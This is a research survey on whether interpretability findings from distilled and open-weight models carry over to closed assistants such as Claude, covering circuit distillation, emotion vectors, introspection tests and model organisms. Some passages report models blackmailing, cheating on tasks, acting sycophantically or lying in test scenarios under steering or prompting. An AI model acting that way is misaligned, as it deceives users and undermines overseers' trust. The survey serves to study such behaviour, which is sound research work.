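If ordinary distillation doesn't reliably transfer a circuit, a developer can train the student directly to reproduce it. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) used an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model as the teacher and 1- and 3-billion-weight versions as students. One task was entity tracking, in which the model reads where several objects are and then names the contents of one box. The other tested theory of mind, with questions such as where Sarah believes her book is after Tom has moved it without her knowing.

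They began with the heads that make up the circuit for a task in each model. They disabled each head in turn by replacing its activations with their average, and paired student and teacher heads whose removal had a similar effect on accuracy. They then trained the student to lower

loss = loss on the teacher's answers + *λ* × Σ (1 − CKA of each pair of heads)

where *λ* sets how much internal agreement counts. Only the circuit's heads, 11% to 15% of all the student's heads, changed during this training. These are the results for the larger student, with a column for its accuracy when all other heads are disabled:

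| Training | Entity tracking | Entity tracking, circuit alone | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 70% | 58% |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 77% | 75% | 62% |
| Teacher's answers and matched heads | 82% | 79% | 65% |
| Teacher's answers and randomly paired heads | 63% | 61% | 49% |
| The teacher itself | 85% | 81% | 76% |

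Training the student to match its teacher internally worked well for entity tracking but helped much less with theory of mind. Pairing the heads at random left the student worse than before training, so the gains depend on matching the right heads.

The results without the extra term matter most for anyone distilling a closed model. Training the smaller student on the teacher's answers raised its accuracy on entity tracking from 68% to 73% or 75%, depending on which weights changed. But the student became only slightly more like its teacher internally, with the average CKA between matched heads rising from 0.37 to 0.41.

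Adding the CKA term raised the similarity to 0.71. That alone proves little, since the student was trained to increase it, but two independent checks gave consistent results. The student's heads put 56% of their attention on the correct object, compared with 44% after training on answers alone and 37% before training. The heads that mattered most in the student also matched those in the teacher more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.55 instead of 0.27.

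The method requires the teacher's activations, so the teacher can't be a closed assistant. It also requires a previously identified circuit and a student that can already do the task to some extent. Wadhwa and colleagues themselves recommend standard distillation to anyone who wants a generally capable small model.

Their answers were also only a word or two long, and longer answers may transmit more. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) found that distilled students share more of their teacher's most important interactions (combined effects of several parts of the input) than undistilled students do. A distilled student therefore uses its input more like its teacher does, but it could still be using different components to do so.

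### Features in distilled reasoning models

The small Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's text are a closer parallel to students of a closed assistant than DistilGPT-2 is. Researchers have compared them with their base models by using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for two or more models at once. Each feature has a separate vector in each model. The relative length of the two vectors shows which model the feature belongs to:

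share = student's length / (base model's length + student's length)

A share near 0.5 means that both models have the feature, and a share near 1 means that only the student does.

In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on three Qwen students with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights. They used 200 million tokens of R1's reasoning and 200 million tokens of general text. Most features had a share near 0.5, but some belonged mainly to the student, apparently more in the largest model. Several of these were active in passages that expressed doubt about the reasoning or checked a calculation. Strengthening one such feature made a student produce very long reasoning about "What is 5-1?", while strengthening another made it answer quickly and confidently.

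When Baek and Tegmark removed features active on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", the students became much less likely to write those words, while the base models hardly changed. They take this as evidence that the features affect the output only in the students. However, they removed only features with a share above 0.5, which by definition have shorter vectors in the base model, so removing them should affect the base model less anyway. They also didn't examine R1, so they can't tell whether the new features are R1's or ones the students developed to imitate its text.

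In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied the 8-billion-weight Llama student. They ranked features by how much each raised or lowered the probability of "wait" and steered with the 50 at each end of the ranking. Features that lowered it often made the model start again, express doubt or wrap up. Some that raised it just made the model write "wait" over and over. On 100 maths problems, steering with three features left accuracy close to the original 81%, and a fourth reduced it to 61%.

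Those repetitions illustrate a wider difficulty in identifying reasoning features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) argues that many supposed reasoning features only detect words that are common in reasoning. Such a feature can distinguish reasoning from other text, and steering with it can produce more of those words, even if it has nothing to do with how the model solves a problem. A student with a feature for "wait" could therefore have learned R1's way of writing without learning how R1 decides that a step is wrong.

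#### With the teacher in the comparison

In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (September 2026) studied the teachers as well as the students. They started with the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen student of R1 and trained it further by on-policy distillation from three other reasoning models, one at a time. For each teacher, they trained one crosscoder on the student before distillation, the student afterwards, and the teacher.

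The student gained no features from any of the three teachers, although two of them had 42 and 30 features that were mainly their own. Over 98% of the features it often used were active at most 20% more or less often after distillation than before. The changes that did occur brought the student closer to the teacher. With one teacher, a feature for "Wait" became active 35% less often, close to the teacher's own rate. Yu and colleagues conclude that the student learns to change the proportions in which it uses features it already shares with the teacher. One of their three cases is weak evidence for this, because distillation hardly changed the student's output in that case.

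They also tested SFT on a teacher's rollouts, which is what a developer does with a closed assistant. The teacher was a version of Qwen3 4B trained with reinforcement learning, and the student was the smaller Qwen3 1.7B base model. SFT added no features either, but it changed how often existing ones were active, which made later on-policy distillation work better. After both stages, the student averaged 22.0% on three maths competitions, compared with 17.6% after on-policy distillation alone.

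To test whether the changed use of features was responsible for the improvement, Yu and colleagues added that change to the activations of a student that had skipped SFT. Under slightly different test conditions, its score rose from 18.6% to 21.3%. Applying the same change to randomly chosen features didn't help. This is good evidence that distillation can improve a student by adjusting features it already has.

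This finding may not hold for a teacher from another company. Yu and colleagues used only Qwen models, so the teacher and student probably had much in common from the start. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their base models and found that they shared most features, but that SFT and reinforcement learning differed sharply in how many features were specific to the fine-tuned model. According to Yu and colleagues, SFT produced many such features in that study, where a separate, stronger model supplied the training solutions. They limit their own conclusion to SFT on rollouts from a teacher that then trains the same student on the same kind of problem.

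An open model trained on Claude's answers is closer to the case where SFT added features. Anyone with the student and its base model could look for new features, but without Claude's activations they couldn't tell whether Claude has them too.

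## Whether a finding made inside one model holds in another

Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's experiments on Claude, but they can repeat them on open models. In 2026, several researchers did this for three of the company's findings. One is about how Claude represents emotions, another is about its ability to notice when researchers have altered its activations, and the most recent is about a small set of representations that it seems to use for reasoning.

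A finding can hold in a second model in at least five ways:

- The concept is readable. A simple calculation on the activations, such as a score along a direction, shows whether a text involves the concept.
- The geometry matches. Concepts that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other.
- Steering has the same effect. It changes both models' behaviour in the same way.
- The depth is similar. The concept appears at about the same fraction of the way through the layers.
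- The same circuit produces it. Corresponding components carry out the same steps in both models.

Monitoring a model for signs of desperation requires only that desperation be readable, but making the model calmer also requires that steering work. Anyone who copies Anthropic's choice of layer is also assuming that the right depth is similar in both models.

### From one hypothesis to several questions

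Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that independently trained networks come to contain the same features and circuits, an idea now known as the universality hypothesis. In 2024 Gurnee and colleagues found some support for it when they showed that a few individual neurons recur across separate training runs of GPT-2. The test favoured the hypothesis because the models shared a design.

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, argues that the hypothesis combines several questions with different answers. Wilam compared two code models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, on 58 constructs of the programming language Python and 57 of Rust. For each construct, such as a "for" loop, one set of prompts used it properly and another contained only its keyword, for example in a comment. Wilam recorded which neurons were active on every prompt in each set and calculated

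concept fraction = (neurons active for the construct but not for the bare keyword) / (all neurons active for the construct)

If 1,000 neurons respond to every real "for" loop and 900 of them also respond to the word "for" in comments, the fraction that respond to the loops but not to the word in comments is 0.10.

The two models had broadly similar rankings of constructs by number of dedicated neurons, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the concept fraction peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, whichever language the code was in. Wilam concludes that content is universal but its organization isn't. Two models are too few to show how general this is. Wilam's "circuits" are sets of neurons that respond to a construct, not traced sequences of steps, so the similar rankings aren't evidence that the two models compute anything in the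 same way.

Traced circuits are harder to compare, because researchers can't always find the same circuit twice in one model. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two automated methods to find circuits for six tasks in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Using both methods on the same task gave circuits with an overlap of only 0.23, whereas using one of the methods on two different tasks gave an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method evidently affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

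Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time) were consistent across examples. But switching off a task's own circuit hurt performance only slightly more than switching off another task's circuit. With one of the methods, the difference was 0.7 percentage points. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their tasks, but the circuit for a typical example shared only about 4% of its neurons with the circuit for the task as a whole. So if two models appear to use matching heads for a task, the match may only show that both have general-purpose heads, and a mismatch may result from the method rather than a difference between the models.

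### Emotion vectors

In April 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an activation direction for each of 171 emotions. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, describes how they extracted these emotion vectors:

1. Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in all. The prompt told it not to name the emotion.
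2. The researchers ran the stories through the model and recorded the activations in a layer about two-thirds of the way through. They averaged over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion is usually clear.
3. They averaged these results over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all 171 emotions.
4. They found the main ways in which activations vary on emotionally neutral dialogues, and removed those components from every vector.

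The main direction of variation among the 171 emotion vectors accounted for about 27% of the total and ordered emotions roughly from unpleasant to pleasant, which psychologists call valence. The second accounted for about 14% and ordered them roughly from calm to excited, or by arousal. The emotions' positions along these two directions correlated with people's ratings, at 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. Steering with the vectors changed which activities Claude preferred and made it more likely to blackmail people or cheat on tasks.

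#### The pattern in open models

Hollowell repeated the extraction on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, using a new set of 205,200 stories by Sonnet 4.5. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested two smaller assistants, the Swiss Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote a set of stories and then processed both sets. The table gives correlations with human ratings, which for the two smaller models come from the layer with the best result.

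| Model | Who wrote the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | Claude | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The valence finding held in all three open models. Gemma-4-E4B's higher correlation of 0.83 doesn't mean that it represents valence better than Claude does, because the two figures were measured differently. Van der Ben and colleagues used a different set of human ratings and only nine stories per emotion, and they picked the best of 40 layers, while Anthropic's figure comes from a single layer. Anthropic also had ratings for only 45 emotions, so given sampling error, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.68 to 0.89, a range that includes every valence figure in the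 table.

The arousal result is less certain. In the smaller models, it depended heavily on who wrote the stories. In Gemma 2 27B, it matched Claude's value almost exactly, but only with the full list of emotions and in late layers, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated.

Hollowell's result also shows that a model can have this structure before anyone trains it to be an assistant. An open model trained on Claude's answers may therefore represent emotions much as Claude does without having learned to do so from Claude.

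#### How much of it is in the words

A much simpler model can produce part of this evidence. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated Anthropic's procedure with static word vectors, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers regardless of context. Averaging the vectors of a story's words was enough to identify its emotion, even on new topics, although the stories never named the emotion. In Anthropic's example of a story about desperation, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him and he is facing arrest. The story doesn't contain the word "desperate", but many of its words often appear near that word in other texts.

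Hollowell found something similar inside Gemma. The fixed vectors that the model looks up for each token, before any layer runs, already had a valence correlation of 0.48. The layers raised it to 0.72, and they raised the arousal correlation much more, from 0.18 to 0.67. Any model that learns which words occur together will probably make emotions readable and get some of the geometry right. Finding both in another language model is therefore weak evidence that the two models process emotions alike.

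#### Twelve models compared directly

Jeong (2026, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*) compared the whole arrangement of 21 emotions in twelve models, a base and an assistant version from each of six families. Like CKA, the method works from similarities within each model. Jeong calculated the similarity between each of the 210 pairs of emotions in each model, then correlated the rankings of those similarities between models. If "afraid" is closer to "anxious" than to "sad", and closer to "sad" than to "happy", in both models, the rankings of these pairs match even if the similarity values differ.

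Among five of the families, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. Within each of these families, the base and assistant versions correlated at 0.92 or more, so post-training had barely changed how the emotions were arranged. The exception was the base version of Gemma 3 1B, whose correlation with every other model was about 0.20. Its activations all point in nearly the same direction, leaving so little difference between emotions that Jeong considers the comparison unreliable.

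The shared geometry is a poor predictor of how a model behaves. One Qwen and one Llama model scored at opposite extremes on two measures of compliance, yet their geometries had a correlation of 0.81.

Jeong also measured how much the results depend on method, by extracting vectors from the same model in different ways:

| What changed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading passages about emotions or writing them | 0.09 | 0.36 |
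| Details of the writing procedure, such as prompts and token position | 0.02–0.03 | 0.02–0.03 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit numbers for the weights | 0.22 | 0.53 |

Jeong got much more similar results from two companies' models measured the same way than from one model measured two ways. It is therefore hard to tell whether a failed replication is due to the model or the method, especially since Anthropic didn't release its code and others have to reconstruct its procedure from a description.

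#### Different depths

In Apertus-8B, the main axis of variation was almost uncorrelated with valence in the first half of the network. The correlation then rose quickly, passing 0.60 about 63% of the way through. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation peaked between 30% and 40% of the way through and, with stories written by Apertus, fell almost to zero two layers after that range. A researcher who looked only two-thirds of the way through, the depth Anthropic used, would have found little sign of valence in Gemma.

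Van der Ben and colleagues used CKA to compare the layers and found no abrupt change in Gemma where the correlation collapsed, so the information may still have been present. The emotions probably kept much the same arrangement while some other difference between them became the largest. But a monitoring tool that relied on the largest axis would have stopped working.

#### Steering

Steering Claude towards emotions such as "happy" and "loving" made it more sycophantic, meaning more willing to endorse a user's false or foolish claims. Steering it away from them reduced sycophancy but made it harsher. A later experiment repeated this on the assistant versions of Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, using 100 prompts on topics such as delusions and bad business ideas. Without steering, about 20% of Qwen's answers and 17% of Gemma's were sycophantic. Steering towards the average of "happy", "loving"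 and "proud" raised the rate in both models. Steering away from that average made Qwen somewhat harsher, but Gemma did not become harsh at any strength.

The experimenters suspected that the real cause was a wish for approval, because the direction for approval-seeking overlapped heavily with the one for positive emotion. To separate the two, they removed the shared part:

*c*′ = *c* − (*c*·*p*)*p*

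where *c* is the approval-seeking direction and *p* is the positive-emotion direction, scaled to length 1. Steering with *c* raised sycophancy to about 80% in Qwen and 62% in Gemma. Steering with *c*′ didn't raise it at all, and in Qwen the rate ended up at about 18%, hardly below where it started. In both models, then, approval-seeking increases sycophancy only through what it has in common with happiness and pride.

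Steering worked much less well in Hong's *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (2026), which tested Llama 3.1 8B. Hong had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and turned its choices into ratings, as chess federations do with the results of games. Activities that activated the vector for "hostile" had lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.71, compared with −0.74 in Claude. But steering had a very different effect on the two models:

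| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with a positive emotion | +212 points ("blissful") | −4.6 points ("content") |
| Steering with "hostile" | −303 points | +0.7 points |
| Correlation between an emotion's link with preference and its effect when steered | 0.85 | −0.96 |

Only three of the 35 emotions Hong tested moved Llama's ratings in the expected direction. Hong still regards the strong correlation as evidence that the vectors influence Llama's choices. Hong attributes the reversed sign to Llama's safety training, suggesting that positive emotions make the model reject unsafe activities so firmly that the average rating falls.

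That explanation is doubtful. In a smaller trial run on the same Llama model, all ten emotions moved the ratings in the expected direction, so the reversal can't be due to the model alone. The effects in Llama are also tiny. Hong notes that Llama's ratings cover a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, but the effect of the positive emotion was 46 times smaller. Emotions predict preferences in both models, but the evidence that they drive preferences in the same way comes only from Claude.

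### Reports of injected concepts

A model that could reliably report its own internal states would save researchers much of the work of reading them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey told Claude models that researchers might inject a "thought" into their activations, and asked whether they noticed one. On some trials, Lindsey injected a concept, such as text in capital letters, by adding its activation direction. To succeed, the model had to report the injection and name the concept before writing anything that could give the concept away, and it had to remain coherent.

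Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength, and almost never reported an injection when there hadn't been one. Injecting about two-thirds of the way through the network worked best. Other Claude models did worse, and base models showed no reliable ability. The model has to report the injection before it writes about the concept, because a model that had already begun to write about shouting could work out the concept from its own words. Lindsey warns that even in the successful trials, Claude may have invented the rest of its description, such as a remark that the thought felt "overly intense".

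#### A failure in the largest Llama

One researcher repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, among the largest open-weight assistants, and got no successes in 400 trials. In 80 trials without an injection, the model never reported one. When the injection was weak, Llama wrote coherently but didn't mention the concept. When it was strong, Llama named the concept but wrote nonsense, such as long runs of the word "caps". Trying more finely spaced strengths and three other layers didn't change the result.

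Chance can't explain this result. The main test used five strengths, with 80 trials at each. If even one strength had worked as well as in Claude, it should have produced about 16 successes. But the test covered only two concepts, "love" and capital letters, and those might be particularly hard for Llama to detect. The researcher also had to run the model with its weights compressed to 8 bits. Jeong's results suggest that this could matter, although Jeong studied emotion vectors and used a different kind of 8-bit compression.

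#### Weaker signs in other models

*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a positive result in an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The researchers measured whether injecting a concept raised the probability that the model would answer yes, which is a more sensitive test than waiting for it to write that it had noticed something. They injected the concept only while the model was processing the first turn of the conversation, so it had to detect the change from the stored results of that turn. Two larger models also showed the effect. In Qwen, the signal was strongest a few layers before the end and then dropped sharply, so someone reading only the written answers could have missed it.

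A higher probability of "yes" is weaker evidence than a correct description, because steering might simply make a model more agreeable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) mentions a control question for this, "Do you believe that 1+1=3?". It also describes an experiment by Lederman and Mahowald, who found that open models could tell that something was wrong but often guessed the wrong concept. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), those guesses tend to be common words. The paper argues that a model may be reacting to an irregularity, much as it would to a strange sentence, without representing anything about its own state. *Latent Introspection* cites a supporting finding that models passing the detection test can't reliably distinguish an altered activation from a matching change in the text.

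Training can greatly improve the reports. Rivera and Africa fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect steering. It then detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of concepts it hadn't trained on, with no false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* treats this as a sign that models have more ability than they normally show. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that fine-tuning may install a new mechanism for the task, in which case the result doesn't show what the model could do before.

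#### Scale, training or method

The researcher who tested Llama 405B tentatively concludes that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training, at the scale of its largest models. Lindsey's results give some support to the role of post-training, because Claude's base models failed and versions trained only to be helpful did worse than the usual ones. Rivera and Africa's experiment also shows that post-training can produce accurate reports, but it used a Qwen model, so Anthropic's training doesn't seem to be necessary.

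Scale alone is unlikely to explain this. A model with 32 billion weights can learn the task, but one more than twelve times as large failed it without special training. Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of Opus, so it's hard to say more.

Differences in method could explain much of the rest. The Claude and Llama experiments differed in numerical precision, injection software and the number of concepts tested, and the positive result in Qwen relied on a different definition of success. The null result in Llama rules out the claim that any large assistant can do what Opus did. Separating the effect of Anthropic's training from the effects of experimental details would require testing many concepts in several open assistants at full precision and scoring the results by Lindsey's four criteria.

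### The global workspace

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) claims that Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps a small set of representations that it can report, hold in mind and reason with, while most of its processing goes on without them. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

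The researchers looked for these representations with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. Suppose someone changes the activations *h*ₗ in layer *l* very slightly. The change passes through the later layers and alters the final activations, which determine the next word. The lens averages this effect over 1,000 texts and over all later positions in each text:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*ₗ

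Multiplying a layer's activations by *J*ₗ and converting the result into word scores gives a list of words the model is inclined to output at some point, though not necessarily next. When Claude internally computes 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the list contains 9 and then 7.

Gurnee and colleagues also swapped one word's representation for another's. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" as Claude read a Spanish passage, it answered that the passage was in French and gave "bonjour" as the word for "hello", but it kept writing fluent Spanish. Suppressing these representations altogether impaired multi-step reasoning but left most basic abilities intact.

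#### Replications

Anthropic invited outside comments and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One contributor, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had repeated some of Anthropic's experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B with two junior researchers. An independent developer tested five much smaller models in *small models have a global workspace*. The table compares both sets of results with Anthropic's.

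| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Unspoken intermediate steps appear in the lens | Found in Qwen 3.6, in small Qwen3 models and often in GPT-2 |
| Geometry | Less than 10% of the variation in a layer belongs to the workspace | Variation along the lens's main directions is about twice the chance level in Qwen3, and at chance in GPT-2 |
| Steering | Swapping a concept changes answers that depend on it | Works for some tasks in Qwen 3.6 and for 38% to 49% of questions in Qwen3, but never in GPT-2 |
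| Depth | A distinct band of middle layers | Two or three overlapping bands in Qwen 3.6 |
| Circuit | Many components read from and write to the workspace | Neither replication reports a test |

Another reproduction, published as code, reports that five of six main findings held in four Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models and were clearest in the largest.

Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the evidence on reasoning is mixed. As with the Dallas prompt, a model may complete "The capital of the country that makes champagne is" in two steps, first identifying France and then Paris. If so, swapping the direction for "France" with another country's should change the answer. But the swap could also work because the directions for "France" and "Paris" are similar, so replacing one partly replaces the other. In that case, swapping the direction for "Paris" should work at least as well.

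In Claude's middle layers, swapping the country worked much better than swapping the capital, which supports the two-step account. In Qwen 3.6, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy to require two steps. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic also failed, which he thinks could be because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. Swaps involving different languages and misspelled words worked as they had in Claude.

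The same doubt applies to the Qwen3 results, since the developer doesn't report swapping the answers for comparison. GPT-2 is still a useful contrast, because the lens showed the intermediate step in 13 of the 22 questions that the two GPT-2 models answered correctly, but swapping that step never changed the answer. A concept can evidently be readable in a model that doesn't use it the way Claude seems to. The numbers are small, though, and the GPT-2 models got so few of these questions right that they may have memorized those answers.

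A Qwen3 base model with no assistant training had the highest success rate, 18 of 37 questions. This fits Anthropic's finding that Claude's base model already has a workspace, to which post-training adds the Assistant's reactions. The open models showed much less evidence of being able to report what is in the workspace, the ability Anthropic used to identify it. Nanda found only a weak effect in Qwen 3.6. Each of the five small models gave at most one valid report that matched what the lens had shown beforehand, even those whose answers the developer could change by editing the same representations.

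## What an open model can show about a closed one

A researcher who wants to know how Claude does something could train an open "student" model on Claude's answers and look inside the student. If the student behaves like Claude and uses mechanism *M*, the researcher would infer that Claude uses *M* too. Nobody seems to have published a study that distilled a closed assistant for this purpose, so the evidence on whether the inference works is indirect. It comes from studies that looked inside students of open teachers such as DeepSeek-R1, and from studies that compared closed models with existing open ones.

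### What the argument leaves out

The conclusion doesn't follow without three further premises:

- The student resembles this particular teacher, and not just assistants in general.
- *M* produces the behaviour in the student, and doesn't merely accompany it.
- A teacher that worked differently would probably have produced a student that worked differently too.

It is hard to show that an open model resembles one particular teacher. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a set of tests from July 2026, gave seven models reasons to lie in five invented scenarios. Kimi K3, which sometimes called itself Claude, lied in about 1% of 120 trials, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both almost never lied. K3 also lacked Claude's phrasing. Sonnet prefaced 88% of its answers with wording like "I want to be direct with you", while K3 did so in only 11%. If researchers found the mechanism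 behind K3's honesty, they would have about as much reason to attribute it to GPT-5.2 as to Claude.

GLM 5.2's behavior also depends on the system prompt. It lied in 63% to 69% of trials with no system prompt and in 22% when told that it was Claude. Telling it that it was a different assistant had much the same effect. A researcher would have to examine GLM under a prompt that makes it behave like the supposed teacher, because findings under other prompts might not apply to the teacher.

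Showing that *M* produces the behaviour requires an intervention such as steering or patching, which anyone can do on an open student. Linking *M* to the teacher is harder, because similar behaviour is weak evidence of similar internals. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) trained 24 copies of a Qwen base model, each on a different trait, and measured how training shifted their activations. The traits' effects on behaviour reduced to six factors, but only one, empathy, also appeared in the activations more clearly than chance would explain.

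How much the student's mechanism reveals about the teacher's depends on a likelihood ratio:

ratio = P(student uses *M*, if the teacher does) / P(student uses *M*, if the teacher doesn't)

Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that Claude uses *M*. If 90% of students would use *M* after learning from a teacher that does, and 60% would use it even if the teacher didn't, because their base models already had it, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Finding *M* in the student raises the probability for Claude only from 50% to 60%. If only 10% of students would use *M* without learning it from the teacher, the same finding would raise the probability to 90%.

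These percentages are made up, but researchers could measure real ones with open teachers. They would train two teachers to reach the same answers by different methods, distil each into several students, and see which method the students use. Until then, it seems safer to assume a low ratio, because in the entity-tracking experiment described earlier, training on a teacher's answers hardly made the student more like the teacher internally.

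Failing to find a mechanism in open models is even weaker evidence about a closed one. Claude Opus could sometimes report that researchers had altered its activations, but none of the eight open models tested in Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) could detect such changes better than chance.

### The same answer for different reasons

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study from Meta, measured how well open models can stand in for closed ones. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, they calculated how strongly a model favoured one answer:

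*ℓ* = log P(yes) − log P(no)

They then deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt and recorded how much *ℓ* changed. Two models that rely on the same evidence should respond similarly to the same deletions. The table gives the median agreement between pairs of models as *r*², the share of the variation in one model's changes in *ℓ* that the other's changes account for.

| What they compared | Median *r*² |
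|---|---|
| Strength of the answer | 0.72 |
| Effect of deleting a sentence | 0.45 |
| Effect of deleting a single word | 0.17 |
| Attention to each part of the prompt, open models only | 0.90 |
| One model's attention with another's reaction to deletions | 0.002 |

In the last two rows, the open models attended to nearly the same parts of the prompt, but this didn't predict which sentences affected the answer, so comparisons of internals need caution.

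The models agree on answers partly because both are often right. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only questions that had the same correct answer and that both models got right, agreement on the strength of the answer fell to about 0.2, while agreement on deletions was above 0.5. So models may share more of their reasons than the first comparison suggests, at least on questions they both answer correctly.

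An open model can also be a good guide when one sentence in a passage strongly supports the answer. On such questions, Qwen 2.5 14B identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 63% for picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question. On the remaining two-thirds of questions, Qwen was right only 47% of the time.

These tests show which parts of the input matter to a model, not how it processes them. They also require token probabilities, so Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out Claude and GPT-5. One could estimate the probabilities by asking Claude the same question hundreds of times, but that reveals little when it gives the same answer every time. The researchers also didn't distil any of the models, so it's unknown whether training an open model on a closed model's answers would make the two more similar in which parts of the input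 they rely on. Someone who distils GPT-4o could check by running the deletion test on the open model before and after training.

### Models made for study are easier to read

A finding in a student can also be a side effect of fine-tuning. Researchers often create "model organisms" by fine-tuning a model to have one unusual property, such as a false belief, and then test whether their tools can detect it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that this kind of training leaves obvious marks that ordinary assistant training doesn't (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025).

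They ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference in activations halfway through the network:

*δ* = average of (*h* after fine-tuning − *h* before)

The passages had nothing to do with the fine-tuning data, but *δ* revealed what those data were about. Minder and colleagues turned *δ* into words by inserting it into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a token, so the model wrote the token *δ* most resembled. For the cat-loving model from the subliminal learning experiments, which had trained only on numbers, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also steered models with *δ* during unrelated requests. When asked for a joke, a model trained on risky financial advice began to recommend high-growth stocks.

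To measure how much this revealed, they gave the results to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. A second agent could only chat with the model before and after fine-tuning. Another model graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5. The test covered 33 model organisms made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights:

| Agent | Prompts it could send | Identified the broad aim | Identified most details |
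|---|---|---|---|
| With the activation results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the activation results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they reset the models' activations along *δ* to their values before fine-tuning. The models then predicted the fine-tuning data less well. Two of the three also got better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the constant signal had been worsening those predictions.

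Minder and colleagues reduce these traces by mixing unrelated text into the training data. Even one ordinary passage for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad aim of the fine-tuning. However, the added text may also make the model learn the intended property less well. The smallest Llama lost its traces with very little added text, but it also learned the intended false facts less well. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated text as possible without losing the property, but they can't rule out other artefacts.

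A student trained only on Claude's answers about one subject, such as ethical dilemmas, would probably have a large, easily readable direction for that subject that Claude may not have. Training on answers to varied prompts is closer to ordinary assistant training, which left few or no traces when Minder and colleagues tested it. The same concern applies to the evidence that students pick up a teacher's steering vector from number lists, since those students are model organisms too.

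### When the inference is reasonable

Inferring something about Claude from a student model is most reasonable when the claim is modest. If a student represents happiness and sadness far apart, Claude probably does too, because nearly every model tested so far does. But the distillation adds almost no evidence for that conclusion. For a more specific mechanism, a researcher would want evidence that the base model lacked it, that students of Claude acquired it, and that students trained in the same way on other teachers' answers didn't.

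Starting the student from the same weights as its teacher would also help, because hidden traits pass much more reliably between such models. But outsiders don't have the base model behind Claude or GPT, and the companies that do can examine the closed model itself.

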